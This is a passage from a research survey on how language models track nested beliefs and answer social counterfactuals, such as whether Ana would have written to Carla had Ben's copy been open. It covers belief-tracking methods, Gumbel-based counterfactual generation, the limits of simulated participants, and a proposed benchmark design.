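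S3AP, which records what each person saw, raised the average score of seven models on FanToM from 38.5% to 49.6%. A conversation counted as correct only if the model answered every question about it correctly. On 100 Hi-ToM questions, which test nested beliefs, the average rose only from 74.9% to 77.4%, and three of the seven models did worse. S3AP may have helped less with nested beliefs because it has no special way to show who knows what others saw.

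Writing a good record and using one seem to be different skills. OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 82% on ParaToMi, a reworded version of an older false-belief test. Yet the stronger o1 improved from 83.5% to 94.3% when it used records that o3-mini wrote.

Zhou and colleagues also used S3AP to look ahead. An agent proposes an action, a second model predicts how the situation would change and how the other people would respond, and the agent can then revise the action. In role-played conversations where each character has a private goal, this improved scores by up to 18%, with larger gains when the characters' goals conflicted. But when o1 made the predictions for Llama 4 Maverick, Llama scored lower than it did without them.

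Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, model how one person's beliefs affect each other. They used survey data from people caught in wildfires. Their model tracks six beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", each of which a person either holds or doesn't. A language model supplies evidence for each belief and for each pair. The probability of a combination of beliefs is then

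P(combination) ∝ exp(support for each belief + support for each pair).

Suppose Ana may or may not think that Carla is uninformed, and may or may not think that she herself ought to write. If there is no evidence for either belief but holding both adds 1 to the sum, the four combinations have weights 1, 1, 1 and e (about 2.72). The probability that Ana thinks she ought to write is then 0.73 if she thinks Carla is uninformed and 0.5 if she doesn't.

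Chen and colleagues trained the model to predict what residents did, without telling it what the residents believed. It predicted 75% to 94% of intermediate steps, such as looking for information or preparing to leave, depending on which language model supplied the evidence. The best alternative predicted 68%, though some alternatives weren't trained on these fires. For most of the six beliefs, the model's inferences also matched residents' later survey answers better than the alternatives' did. Removing the links between beliefs made the model worse at recovering which beliefs went together but hardly changed how well it recovered single beliefs. These results cover residents' beliefs about the fire, not their beliefs about each other.

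Wang and Tong's Mental World Model framework also follows one person at a time. For each event, a language model proposes up to three ways the person might interpret it. For each one, the model infers the person's thoughts, scores 40 aspects of their state of mind, and gives probabilities for what they will do. The system then averages the predictions, giving more weight to likelier interpretations.

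Past events affect both how the person interprets new ones and how they feel. If θ is an event's importance, from 0 to 1, its effect on the person's state of mind after d days has weight

θ × exp(−d / (3 + 57θ)).

After 30 days, an event of importance 1 keeps about 61% of its initial weight, while one of importance 0.1 keeps about 3%. Wang and Tong chose these numbers by hand, and their results don't show whether real people's feelings fade at this rate.

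Wang and Tong tested the system on sequences of events they wrote themselves. It correctly predicted 95.0% of thoughts and actions, compared with 73.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without the competing interpretations of self and others, its accuracy fell to 62.0%. The system got 83.3% of whole sequences right and Gemini got 16.7%. Those percentages would match five and one out of six sequences, so the advantage looks large but may rest on very few examples.

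### Training models to compare alternatives

Training can build a skill into the model itself. Strat-Reasoner, for example, rewards a model for correctly inferring what its opponent expects. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models to understand what a speaker means by reasoning about what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else.

For example, Ana writes in a note to Carla that Ben has moved the meeting to Room 2. If Ana had thought Carla already knew, she might have written "See you in Room 2" or nothing at all. Carla can compare this counterfactual with the actual note, which presents the move as news, and infer Ana's second-order belief that Carla hadn't heard.

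PragReST uses the same model at every stage:

1. The model writes short situations with a question and an answer, then judges their quality. The researchers keep the better half.
2. The model answers the questions with a prompt that tells it to compare what the speaker said with the alternatives. It judges its own answers, and the researchers keep those it rates as correct.
3. The researchers train the model on these answers with the prompt removed, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
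4. They train it further with reinforcement learning, again using the model's own judgment of whether it answered correctly.

The researchers also trained a version whose prompt asked for careful reasoning about meaning but didn't mention alternatives. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores on three tests.

| Test | Before training | Trained without alternatives | PragReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (several kinds of implied meaning) | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
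| Ludwig (indirect yes or no answers) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| MetoQA (indirect references to things) | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

The average gain was 5.5 points, of which about 2.5 came from comparing alternatives. The 2.5-point estimate is uncertain because the standard errors on each test are between 1.4 and 3 points. But the changes in the models' mistakes fit the explanation. On PragMega, cases where the Qwen models missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, while unsupported inferences didn't become rarer. A model can generate a plausible alternative without good evidence that the speaker would have chosen it.

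### One model of everyone, or one for each person?

Researchers have tried both the joint and the separate models that Mathur and colleagues asked about. The agent in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) keeps its own beliefs separate from the beliefs it attributes to each of the other agents. *SpatialToM* (2026) uses one shared memory and labels each belief with the agent that holds it. *ToMCAT* (2025) trains a single network to predict several types of agent from the viewpoints of different observers.

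These designs show that both approaches are possible, but not which is better. HopTrace's ablations come closest to a comparison. In them, answering from each person's own beliefs hurt performance most. Separate lists of what Ana, Ben and Carla think about the room would all contain "Room 2" and omit Ana's mistake about Carla. But a joint record without groups and arrows also did badly, so a single model of everyone has to represent who knows about whose information.

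Chandra and colleagues give another reason why a single flat model can fail. In their example, Zoe meets Ali at a bar, infers where he works, and uses this to guess which bar he will choose the next day. They point out that no single Bayesian network can represent this, because Zoe's choice depends on an inference she makes inside the model.

On this evidence, the best design is probably a single shared record of events, from which a system works out each person's view when needed. This should also suit counterfactuals, because changing an event once changes everyone's view of it, while separate models of each person's view would each need a matching change. But HopTrace's ablations changed how the program searched the same records, so they didn't compare these two designs. A proper test would build both kinds of model from the same stories and keep everything else equal.

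### Can they rerun a story with one event changed?

RecToM, DEL-ToM and HopTrace can track what everyone believes in a changed story once someone has written it, but they don't predict what people would have done differently. If Ben had copied Carla openly, someone would have to remove Ana's note from the story before using any of these methods. None of them has been tested on such changes. The program that labels DEL-ToM's training examples could also generate examples from changed stories, which might make it easy to train a checker for counterfactual beliefs.

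Editing HopTrace's records gives correct answers for some changes to the story but not for others. If Ben had copied Carla openly, we can replace records 2 and 3 with one record that puts all three people in the same group, and delete the note. Every answer is then correctly "Room 2". But if Ben hadn't copied Carla at all and we just delete record 3, the program outputs that Carla still expects Room 1, even after Ana's note. This is because record 4 marks the note as changing nobody's own belief, which was true only because Carla already knew. The records store what each event did in the actual story, not what it would have done in another one, so the model would have to encode the story again from the point of the change.

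Social world models can also predict actions, so they could in principle infer that an open copy makes the note unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues used theirs only to look ahead from the present, but one could start it from a changed moment in the past. Chen and colleagues changed the beliefs their model had inferred and found that its predicted actions changed too. However, they couldn't check these predictions against what the residents would have done. The links between beliefs in their model also have no direction, so they don't show whether changing one belief would change the other or whether the two just tend to occur together.

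Of these methods, Wang and Tong's has come closest to a test with a changed event. They tested their system on two histories that differ in one detail, and by the end its predictions were close to the two outcomes that human annotators expected. But the later events were the same in both histories. In the moved-meeting example, the change removes a later event, the note, so a system that always keeps later events the same would get it wrong.

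Among studies of training, only Doering and colleagues compared results with an actual rerun. Their study used simulated walkers with beliefs about places, and exact agreement was poor. PragReST teaches models to consider alternatives to a single remark, but its tests don't cover how a conversation would have continued.

A more promising system might combine two of these methods. A program like HopTrace's could compute what everyone believes after each event, and a social world model could use those beliefs to predict what each person does next. The system would then encode that action as a new event and repeat the process. For the open copy, it would find that Ana thinks Carla knows, predict that Ana doesn't write a note, and continue the story without one.

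## Can simulated people be used to answer social counterfactuals?

We can also find out what Ana would have done by having language models act out the story. One model plays Ana, another plays Ben and a third plays Carla, each with its own character description and inbox. We run the scene once with the hidden copy and once with an open copy, then compare the results. Nobody has to specify how a belief leads to a note, because the models supply the behavior. But the two runs may differ by chance, and the models may not behave like the people they stand for.

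### Why running the scene twice isn't enough

A language model's output is usually partly random. If the simulated Ana writes a note in the run with the hidden copy but not in the run with the open copy, the open copy may be the reason. But she might also have skipped the note if the hidden-copy run had been repeated.

Running each version hundreds of times shows how much more often Ana writes when the copy is hidden, but not what would have happened under the other version in the particular run where she wrote. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that says its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue afresh, it may thank the user for asking. A counterfactual should keep whatever led the model to explain its choice, so the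 model should continue with something like "the color of lavender."

Always choosing the most likely word would remove the randomness, but Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that this makes models perform worse. Reusing the same random seed isn't reliable either, because changing the length of the input can cause the same random numbers to be used for different words.

### Keeping the random numbers

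A better method treats the language model as a structural causal model whose background variables are the random numbers. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability p. The sampler then draws a random number u for each token from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest value of

log p + u.

This picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness is in the values of u, so we can keep those values, change the story, and have the model recompute the probabilities.

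To simplify, suppose Ana makes a single choice between writing to Carla and waiting. After Ben's email, the probability is 0.6 that she writes and 0.4 that she waits, and the random numbers are 0.9 for writing and 0.3 for waiting.

| Version | Probabilities (write / wait) | Total for writing | Total for waiting | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 0.6 / 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.9 = 0.39 | −0.92 + 0.3 = −0.62 | Writes |
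| Ben calls the meeting urgent | 0.7 / 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.9 = 0.54 | −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90 | Writes |
| Ben says he may see Carla at lunch | 0.3 / 0.7 | −1.20 + 0.9 = −0.30 | −0.36 + 0.3 = −0.06 | Waits |

Urgency makes Ana more likely to write a note, so if she wrote one in the original run, she also writes one in this run, whatever the random numbers were. In a rerun with new random numbers, she would wait 30% of the time, and it might look as if the urgency had discouraged her from writing.

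Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator during the original run. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to infer the random numbers when nobody saved them, by drawing values that would have produced the observed text. If we know only that Ana wrote, half of the possible values would still have her write after the remark about lunch, so the probability that she still writes is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for a plain rerun. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered random numbers to generate counterfactual student writing, with a setting for how closely the new text should resemble the original.

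The answer of 0.5 depends on how the sampler works. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, two samplers can give identical probabilities in every version of a story and still give different answers to the counterfactual. In the lunch example, such samplers could give any answer from 0 to 0.5. We can choose the sampler for a simulated Ana and know which one we used, but applying its answer to a real person assumes that chance works in her as it does in the sampler.

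### What should stay the same?

Even with the same random numbers, small changes can have large effects. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and kept the random numbers, the story began the same way but ended with the captain reunited with a lost love. Across 2,000 other prompts, reusing the numbers kept the text closer to the original than a plain rerun did. Since an irrelevant detail can still change the outcome, we should check how much Ana's behavior changes when we only rename Room 2 before attributing a change to the hidden copy.

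Reusing the random numbers can also preserve the number of the option an agent chose rather than the action it stood for. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. To estimate what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead, we could reuse the random numbers. That makes option 2 more likely again, but in the lion scene option 2 means facing the animal.

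Their solution is to label the original choice by its meaning, here "cautious", and make cautious actions more likely in the altered scene. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this method preserved the meaning of the original action better than reusing the random numbers. It seems better suited to Ana too, since we want to preserve her considerateness rather than her choice of opening word. But someone has to decide which meanings matter. A label like "considerate" may be too broad if Ana is considerate to friends but not to strangers.

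### What if I had asked for something else?

A conversation also depends on how the other side responds. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies this through a case in which an operator asks an AI agent to set up a mobile network. The agent chooses the settings, the network runs, and the agent reports the results. The operator then wonders what the agent would have reported if the request had been different.

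The agent's random numbers are recorded, but the mobile network's random conditions, such as bursts of traffic, are not. A neural network infers likely conditions from what happened, and a simulator reruns the mobile network under those conditions with the new settings. In 100 test cases, GPT-4 judged which of three reports was closest to the true counterfactual. It chose this method's report 92 times, a plain rerun's report 8 times, and never the report from a third method, which used the simulator without inferring the conditions.

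The researchers knew the true counterfactual because their "real" network was a more detailed simulation, which they reran with the same random seed. Their method can also produce a set of possible reports that contains a good enough one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. To calibrate the set, they need other cases where they know the true counterfactual.

If Ben's email corresponds to the request, his colleagues correspond to the network. They are much harder to simulate than a network because their responses depend on what they think Ben meant and who they think has heard about it. Farzaneh et al. leave settings with several agents to future work.

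### Was the hidden copy necessary, or sufficient?

Most simulations of groups don't try to match individual runs in this way, and researchers often judge them by whether they look realistic. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, argue that looking realistic doesn't justify causal claims. A simulated online argument can be completely believable even if a moderator can't use it to find out whether removing one comment would have kept the argument civil.

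They propose reporting two probabilities that Pearl had defined earlier. The probability of necessity applies when the cause and the outcome both occurred, and is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency applies when neither occurred, and is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome.

Suppose we simulate the moved meeting many times. Ana writes a note in 60% of runs with a hidden copy and 6% of runs with an open one. If hiding the copy never stops her from writing a note she would otherwise have written, there are three kinds of run:

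| What Ana would do | Hidden copy | Open copy | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write either way | Note | Note | 6% |
| Write only if the copy is hidden | Note | No note | 54% |
| Never write | No note | No note | 40% |

The probability of necessity is 54/60 = 0.90, so when Ana wrote a note after a hidden copy, she probably wouldn't have written one after an open copy. The probability of sufficiency is 54/94, or about 0.57, so hiding the copy would have produced a note in only just over half of the open-copy runs that had none.

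In general, if p₁ is the probability of the outcome with the cause and p₀ is the probability without it,

necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁ and sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

These formulas assume that nothing else affects both the cause and the outcome, which holds in a simulation if the researcher sets the cause. They also assume monotonicity, meaning that the cause never prevents the outcome. Monotonicity is less certain with people. For example, Ana might write only when the copy is open, to tell Carla she will see her there. If this explained all the notes in the open-copy runs, necessity would be 1 and sufficiency about 0.64. Without monotonicity, the formulas give lower limits rather than exact values.

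In the lunch example, the same formula gives 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Inferring the random numbers gives the same result because the Gumbel method satisfies monotonicity for a single choice between two options.

Goyal and colleagues imagine a program that replies to the first rude message in an online discussion. If 30% of discussions turn into severe harassment without the program and 8% do with it, the probability that its absence was necessary for the harassment is 0.73, and the probability that its absence would be sufficient to cause harassment is 0.24. A moderator reviewing one bad discussion needs the first number, while a designer deciding whether to use the program everywhere needs the second. Both numbers describe only the simulated world unless the simulated rates match real ones.

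### A hardline Kennedy

*From Script to Stage*, by Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes a simulation of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the normal version, the crisis ended peacefully but with tense relations, as it did in reality. When the researchers made Kennedy consistently hardline, small clashes broke out on October 23 and 24, and the crisis ended in limited conflict.

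Only the normal version can be checked against history, and models know this history well and may be recalling it. The altered version shows at most that the simulation responds in a plausible direction. A single outcome is reported for each version, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Their measure of realism doesn't help much either. GPT-5 mini scored the similarity between the agents' decisions and the historical ones at 72.5 in the normal version and 66.3 in the altered one. Another measure fell only from 53.5 to 50.9, even though one version ended in peace and the other in fighting. A simulation could therefore score almost as well as this one and still get the most important fact wrong, which is whether the crisis led to fighting.

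The framework can also introduce "correction events" when a run departs from its planned storyline. These are useful for reproducing history, but a counterfactual run must be able to depart from the storyline.

### Changing one line in a real conversation

A more modest approach keeps the real people and changes one thing they said. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi et al., 2026) studied people who solved board-game puzzles with an AI coach. A language model made small edits to their real messages to the coach, and the researchers then replayed each version with the same earlier conversation and board position.

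Edits like changing "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" raised the share of replies that gave the best move from 46% to 94%. Turning a question about the next move into one about the last move raised the share of replies that described the board from 16% to 94%. The effects went in the same direction in all four coach models tested, though their size varied. Some edits changed more than the researchers' labels suggest. For example, "What would you recommend now?" became "How did b7 turn out?", which is a different question.

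This is much better evidence than the Kennedy simulation because the coach is the system under study rather than a stand-in for a person. But it covers only the coach's next reply. To continue the conversation, the researchers would have had to simulate what the person said next. They also don't claim that the edits would have changed how well people later played alone.

They had also tried simulating the people from the start. Given examples of real messages to imitate, the simulated players wrote in a style very close to that of real players, with a similarity of 0.97 (1 is identical). But the odds that the coach would give players the best move were less than half as high when real players thought aloud, and more than twice as high when simulated players did.

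### Do simulated people react as real people do?

Experiments offer a more systematic check, because researchers can compare how a change affects real and simulated participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews such comparisons. In the largest, which covered 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. In that comparison and another of 70 survey experiments, simulated and real effect sizes were moderately to highly correlated, but the simulated effects were too large.

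Models did worse when the effect of one change depended on another condition. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects in published studies but only 46% to 63% of these interaction effects. Social counterfactuals often involve interactions. For example, an open copy affects the note only if Ana is the sort of person who would have written one.

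Choosing the most realistic simulation may not improve estimates of an intervention's effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that had tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. They compared three small or older LLMs with simple regressions fitted to human data. The LLMs predicted individual answers about as well as the regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24. But the LLMs' estimates of how much the interventions changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

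Across countries, accuracy in predicting people's answers correlated at only 0.10 with accuracy in predicting the effects of interventions. When Li and Ji chose the prompt whose simulated answers best matched those of people who had received no intervention, the estimated effects became less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, and a researcher without experimental results could not have detected this.

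The errors were largest for behavior. In people, belief in climate change correlated at 0.11 with climate-friendly action. In one model, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with a prompt to reason from a psychological theory. The models seem to overstate how consistently people act on their beliefs. In the example of the moved meeting, a model could correctly simulate that Ana thinks Carla is uninformed, but greatly overestimate the chance that Ana acts on that belief.

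The objection is therefore serious, though it doesn't make simulation useless. Newer models may do better than the three Li and Ji tested, and the 81% figure suggests that models often get the direction of an effect right. But these experiments mostly measure how individuals respond to a text or a task. When simulated people interact, each one responds to any errors in the others' behavior, so good results for individuals may not carry over to groups.

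*IntervenSim* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulated how online audiences react when governments or media intervene in a news story. It matched real patterns of attention much better than earlier systems, reducing one measure of error by 41.6%. But matching what happened after an intervention doesn't show what would have happened without it.

Hullman and colleagues recommend using simulations alone to explore ideas and choose which experiments to run, and combining simulated data with a sample of real people to reach firmer conclusions. Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated employees write a note after a hidden copy. We put 200 real employees in the same position, and 45% write, compared with 55% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation is 10 points too high for this sample, so we correct the estimate from 60% to 50%. We can do the same for an open copy and compare the two corrected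 figures to estimate the effect of hiding the copy, provided the real sample represents the people we want to know about.

Like the policy studies described earlier, this gives an average effect, not an answer about one particular Ana.

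## How could the combined ability be tested?

No published test seems to cover what people would have thought about each other's beliefs in a different social situation. Researchers have already built most of the parts for such a test. The design proposed here combines them, but nobody has tried it.

### What the test needs

The change to the story can be small, but it has to be specified fully enough that nobody has to guess what else changes with it. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two language models, each assigned a profession, try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. One word suits player 1's profession, one suits player 2's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. If both players know both professions, they should pick the word that suits both. If only player 1 knows both, they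 should pick the word that suits player 2's profession, because that is the only profession player 2 knows. If neither knows the other's profession, they should pick the unrelated word. The words and players are the same in all three cases, so the right move depends only on who knows what.

A test's correct answers should come from a formal model. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) does this for 1,400 puzzles based on the classic muddy children puzzle. Each child can see the other children's foreheads but not their own. A parent announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks the children whether they know if their own is muddy. To determine what each child can know, a program lists the possible worlds and removes those that each announcement or answer rules out.

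These puzzles contain only public announcements, so they have nothing like a hidden copy. The product update can handle a hidden copy, and software for dynamic epistemic logic already exists, such as SMCDEL, which *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) cites. The program would also need plausibility rankings, because Ana's note contradicts what she thinks Carla believes, and a rule for what people do, because the logic doesn't predict behavior.

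Questions meant to test depth should have full effective order in both the original story and the changed version, so that a different event settles each prefix. If we check only the original, we may miss questions that the change has made shallow.

Testers should ask questions before and after each change of belief, as in the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues planned, because later text can reveal the answer. Gabay and colleagues asked about each puzzle only in the round when a child could first work out the answer, since the child's own past replies would reveal it in later rounds. Ana's note similarly reveals that she thought Carla hadn't heard, so the model should answer questions about that belief before it reads the note.

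Finally, the test has to include a change in one person's belief that changes what someone else believes. Otherwise, a model could pass by updating a single belief and leaving the rest of the story unchanged.

### Eight questions about the moved meeting

The model reads this story:

Ana, Ben and Carla have a meeting in Room 1, and all three know it. Ben moves it to Room 2 and emails Ana, with a hidden copy to Carla. Everyone reads their messages and expects the others to read theirs. Ana assumes the only recipients are the ones she can see, and Ben and Carla know she assumes this. Ana writes to any colleague she thinks expects the wrong room. Ben and Carla don't know she does this, and Ben never hears about any note she writes.

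The model then answers eight questions about what would have happened if Ben had put Carla's name where Ana could see it, with everything else the same up to that moment. The questions come in four pairs, and in each pair the change alters only one of the two answers.

| Pair | Question | Hidden copy (actual) | Open copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Just after the email, where does Ana think Carla thinks the meeting is? | Room 1 | Room 2 |
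| A | Just after the email, where does Carla think the meeting is? | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| B | Just after the email, where does Carla think Ana thinks Carla thinks the meeting is? | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| B | Just after the email, where does Carla think Ana thinks the meeting is? | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| C | Does Ana write to Carla about the room? | Yes | No |
| C | Does Carla go to Room 2? | Yes | Yes |
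| D | At the end of the day, where does Ben think Ana thinks Carla thinks the meeting is? | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| D | At the end of the day, where does Ana think Carla thinks the meeting is? | Room 2 | Room 2 |

The second question in pair D repeats the first question in pair A at a later time. By then the actual Ana has sent her note, so the answer is the same in both versions. The first question in pair D shows why the story must be so detailed. If Ben knew that Ana writes such notes, he would expect her to have told Carla, and the answer for the hidden copy would be Room 2.

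### Scoring the pairs

A model that ignores the change and always gives the answer for the actual story gets the four unchanged answers right, so it scores 50% on single questions. It scores zero if it earns credit only when both answers in a pair are right. A model that assumes every answer changes would get the same two scores. With two options per question, random guessing gets both answers in a pair right with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

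Models sometimes give the same answer to nearly every question. Gabay and colleagues found that a small model, Olmo 3-7B-Instruct, answered "No" 99% of the time on one set of puzzles. "No" was correct for 45% of them, so the model would have scored about 45% without reasoning.

The pair rule doesn't stop every shortcut. With the open copy, nobody has a false belief, so a model that only knows where the meeting is can answer "Room 2" to every question about a room, get pairs A, B and D right, and score 75%. The open copy also lowers the effective order of pair A's first question from two to one, because the email settles both prefixes.

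Adding one event to both versions fixes this. After reading the email but before writing to anyone, Ana hears privately from the caretaker that a burst pipe has forced the meeting into Room 3. She now thinks the meeting is in Room 3, but she thinks Carla expects Room 1 if the copy was hidden and Room 2 if it was open. In both cases, different events determine the answers for the two prefixes, and the meeting's real location is a wrong answer.

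It also helps to run the test in both directions, starting half the time from the open copy and asking what would have happened with a hidden one. The table shows how some simple strategies do on pair A after the caretaker's news. Each cell gives the answer about what Ana thinks Carla thinks, then the answer about what Carla thinks.

| Strategy | Told hidden, asked about open | Told open, asked about hidden |
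|---|---|---|
| *Correct answers* | Room 2, Room 2 | Room 1, Room 2 |
| Repeat the answers for the story as told | Room 1, Room 2 | Room 2, Room 2 |
| Give the real location | Room 3, Room 3 | Room 3, Room 3 |
| Give the first room mentioned | Room 1, Room 1 | Room 1, Room 1 |
| Give Carla's own belief | Room 2, Room 2 | Room 2, Room 2 |

Only the last strategy succeeds, and only in one direction. It is worth blocking because *Beyond Belief Nesting* found that when two open-weight models got second-order questions wrong, they usually gave the belief of the last person named. With three rooms to choose from, guessing gets both answers in a pair right one time in nine.

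With the caretaker's news in the story, Ana would write to Carla about Room 3 whichever way Ben copied her, so the note no longer depends on the change. The test therefore needs some stories with the news to check depth and others without it to check the chain of reactions.

The test also needs many different plots. If a model got 60% of 200 independent pairs right, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. But if the 200 pairs were variants of ten plots, a model might get all the variants of a plot right or all of them wrong, which would make the true margin much larger. Adding new plots would reduce the margin more than reusing old plots with new names and settings.

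### Finding out why a model fails

A low score could mean that the model can't follow nested beliefs, can't reason about counterfactuals or can't combine the two. Two control tests would help separate these explanations. In one, the model reads the open-copy version as an ordinary story and answers the same questions. In the other, it answers counterfactual questions about plain facts, such as where a parcel would be if a driver had taken another road.

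Suppose a model gets 80% of the pairs right on the first control and 70% on the second. If the combined questions required only these two skills, the model should get at least 50% of the pairs right, even if it failed entirely different pairs on each control. A score of 30% would therefore suggest a separate problem with combining the skills. This assumes that the controls are as hard as the matching parts of the combined questions, which the researchers would have to check.

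*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues more generally that a benchmark score supports a claim about an ability only if a theory specifies how that ability relates to others and the results fit the theory. Here the theory predicts that a model that does poorly on either control will also do poorly on the combined questions. A model that did well on them anyway would probably be using a shortcut.

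### What critics say about existing tests

In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into two steps. The first is deciding whether to think about other people's minds and how deeply, and the second is drawing the right conclusions. They argue that most tests of language models cover only the second step, because the question reveals how deep the reasoning must go. To check this, they asked models to state the order of theory of mind that each question in two existing tests requires. GPT-4o was nearly perfect, although both tests are hard.

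The question "Where does Ana think Carla thinks the meeting is?" is flawed as a test because it tells the model whose beliefs to consider. "Does Ana write to Carla?" doesn't mention beliefs, yet the answer depends on what Ana thinks Carla thinks. A good test would include both kinds of question. If a model got the first kind right and the second wrong, it could reason about nested beliefs but hadn't recognized that it needed to.

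Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that models can also be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. A model might say that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Or it might fail because the story is long, has many characters or depends on a physical fact. For example, early models failed a false-belief task when a bag with a misleading label was transparent, but people also did worse on such altered versions. Hu and colleagues recommend listing these extra demands and adding control questions that share them.

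Their point about wording is harder to deal with. In a written story, every detail seems to be there for a reason. If we say that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a bag, readers may conclude that she will rely on the label. The moved meeting has the same problem, because telling readers which names Ana can see gives away her mistake. But if we leave that detail out, the answer is no longer certain.

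One solution is to add equally detailed sentences that don't affect the answers, such as one about how Ben writes his subject lines. Some questions could then change one of these details instead. If Ben had written "Room change" rather than "Change of room", every answer should stay the same. A model that changes its answers anyway is reacting to the word "if", not to what Ana can see.

### Stories that models may have seen

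Hu and colleagues also describe "training away", in which a company trains a model on the questions it got wrong. The model's score then rises even if its reasoning doesn't improve. They recommend testing models that don't change, ideally ones that outside researchers can inspect. Computed answers also offer some protection, because a program can produce new questions for each round of testing.

Tests should vary who receives which message as well as what the message is about, because changing only the names and setting may not reveal that a model relies on a learned pattern. Gabay and colleagues compared classic puzzles with new stories that had the same logic, such as one about gymnasts waiting to hear whether they have reached a final. Most models did well on both when everyone could see everyone else, but every model's accuracy fell sharply when each person could see only a random selection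 of the others. In this second condition, GPT-5 did better on the new stories, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did better on the classics. The models had learned a pattern that carried over to new stories but not to changes in who could see whom. The study tested mostly 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

### Where right answers could come from in real life

A counterfactual question about an invented story has a right answer because the writer sets the rules. There is no record of how a real interaction would have gone under different conditions, but researchers have three main substitutes for one.

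One option is a scripted story with several branches, like the game Huang and colleagues used. They could check 56.4% of their answers directly against what appears on screen or in the game's official flowchart, and the rest required a short derivation. But the helicopter question showed that the answers depend on what the game's writers decided.

Another way to test the combined ability is to have the model interact with programmed agents. Researchers can change one thing and run the agents again to see exactly what would have happened, even over a long chain of reactions. But the agents are only as realistic as their rules.

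The third is a randomized experiment with people. We could put 200 employees in Ana's position, show half of them an email with a hidden copy and half an email with an open copy, and see who writes a note. Like the policy studies, this gives only an average effect, because we see each person in only one condition. The table shows two offices that would produce the same results, with numbers out of 100 people.

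| What a person would do | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Write either way | 20 | 0 |
| Write only if the copy is hidden | 30 | 50 |
| Write only if the copy is open | 0 | 20 |
| Never write | 50 | 30 |
| **Total who write after a hidden copy** | **50** | **50** |
| **Total who write after an open copy** | **20** | **20** |

In office 1, 20 of the 50 people who wrote after a hidden copy would also have written after an open one, while in office 2 none would have. If Ana wrote after a hidden copy, the chance that she would also have written after an open one is therefore 40% in office 1 and zero in office 2, and we can't tell from the experiment which office she works in. Testing each person twice would help a little, but someone who learned about hidden copies in the first round will read the next email differently.

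We can still use experiments to score a model's predictions about groups. We could ask the model how many people out of 100 would write under each condition, and how many would think that Carla expects Room 1. We could compare its answers with what participants did and what they told us just after reading the email. This would measure the second-order beliefs of people actually in the situation, which written tests can't do.

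Realistic tests will probably have to be limited to second- and third-order beliefs. Annotators for Bawatneh and colleagues examined stories from an existing test and found occasional second- and third-order beliefs, but no fourth-order ones that the text reliably supported.

### When people disagree about the answer

If people disagree about a computed answer, either the story is unclear or some of them have made a mistake. But they can disagree about whether Ana's note was helpful or meddling even when the story is clear and nobody has made a mistake. Mathur and colleagues point out that the people in an interaction and the annotators watching it may interpret it differently, and that their interpretations can change as it goes on. They doubt that a single label can capture these varied interpretations, and suggest using descriptions in ordinary language instead.

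A majority vote can also make a close call look certain. For the moral dilemmas in their game, Huang and colleagues count the most popular choice as correct, but they describe the majority choice as a fact about the people who chose to play, not about what is right. Keeping the whole distribution of responses would be more informative. If 60% of people think Ana would write a note, a model that gives a 60% probability should score better than one that is certain she would. If we score predictions by squared error against individual responses, where lower is better, the first model averages 0.24 and the second 0.40.

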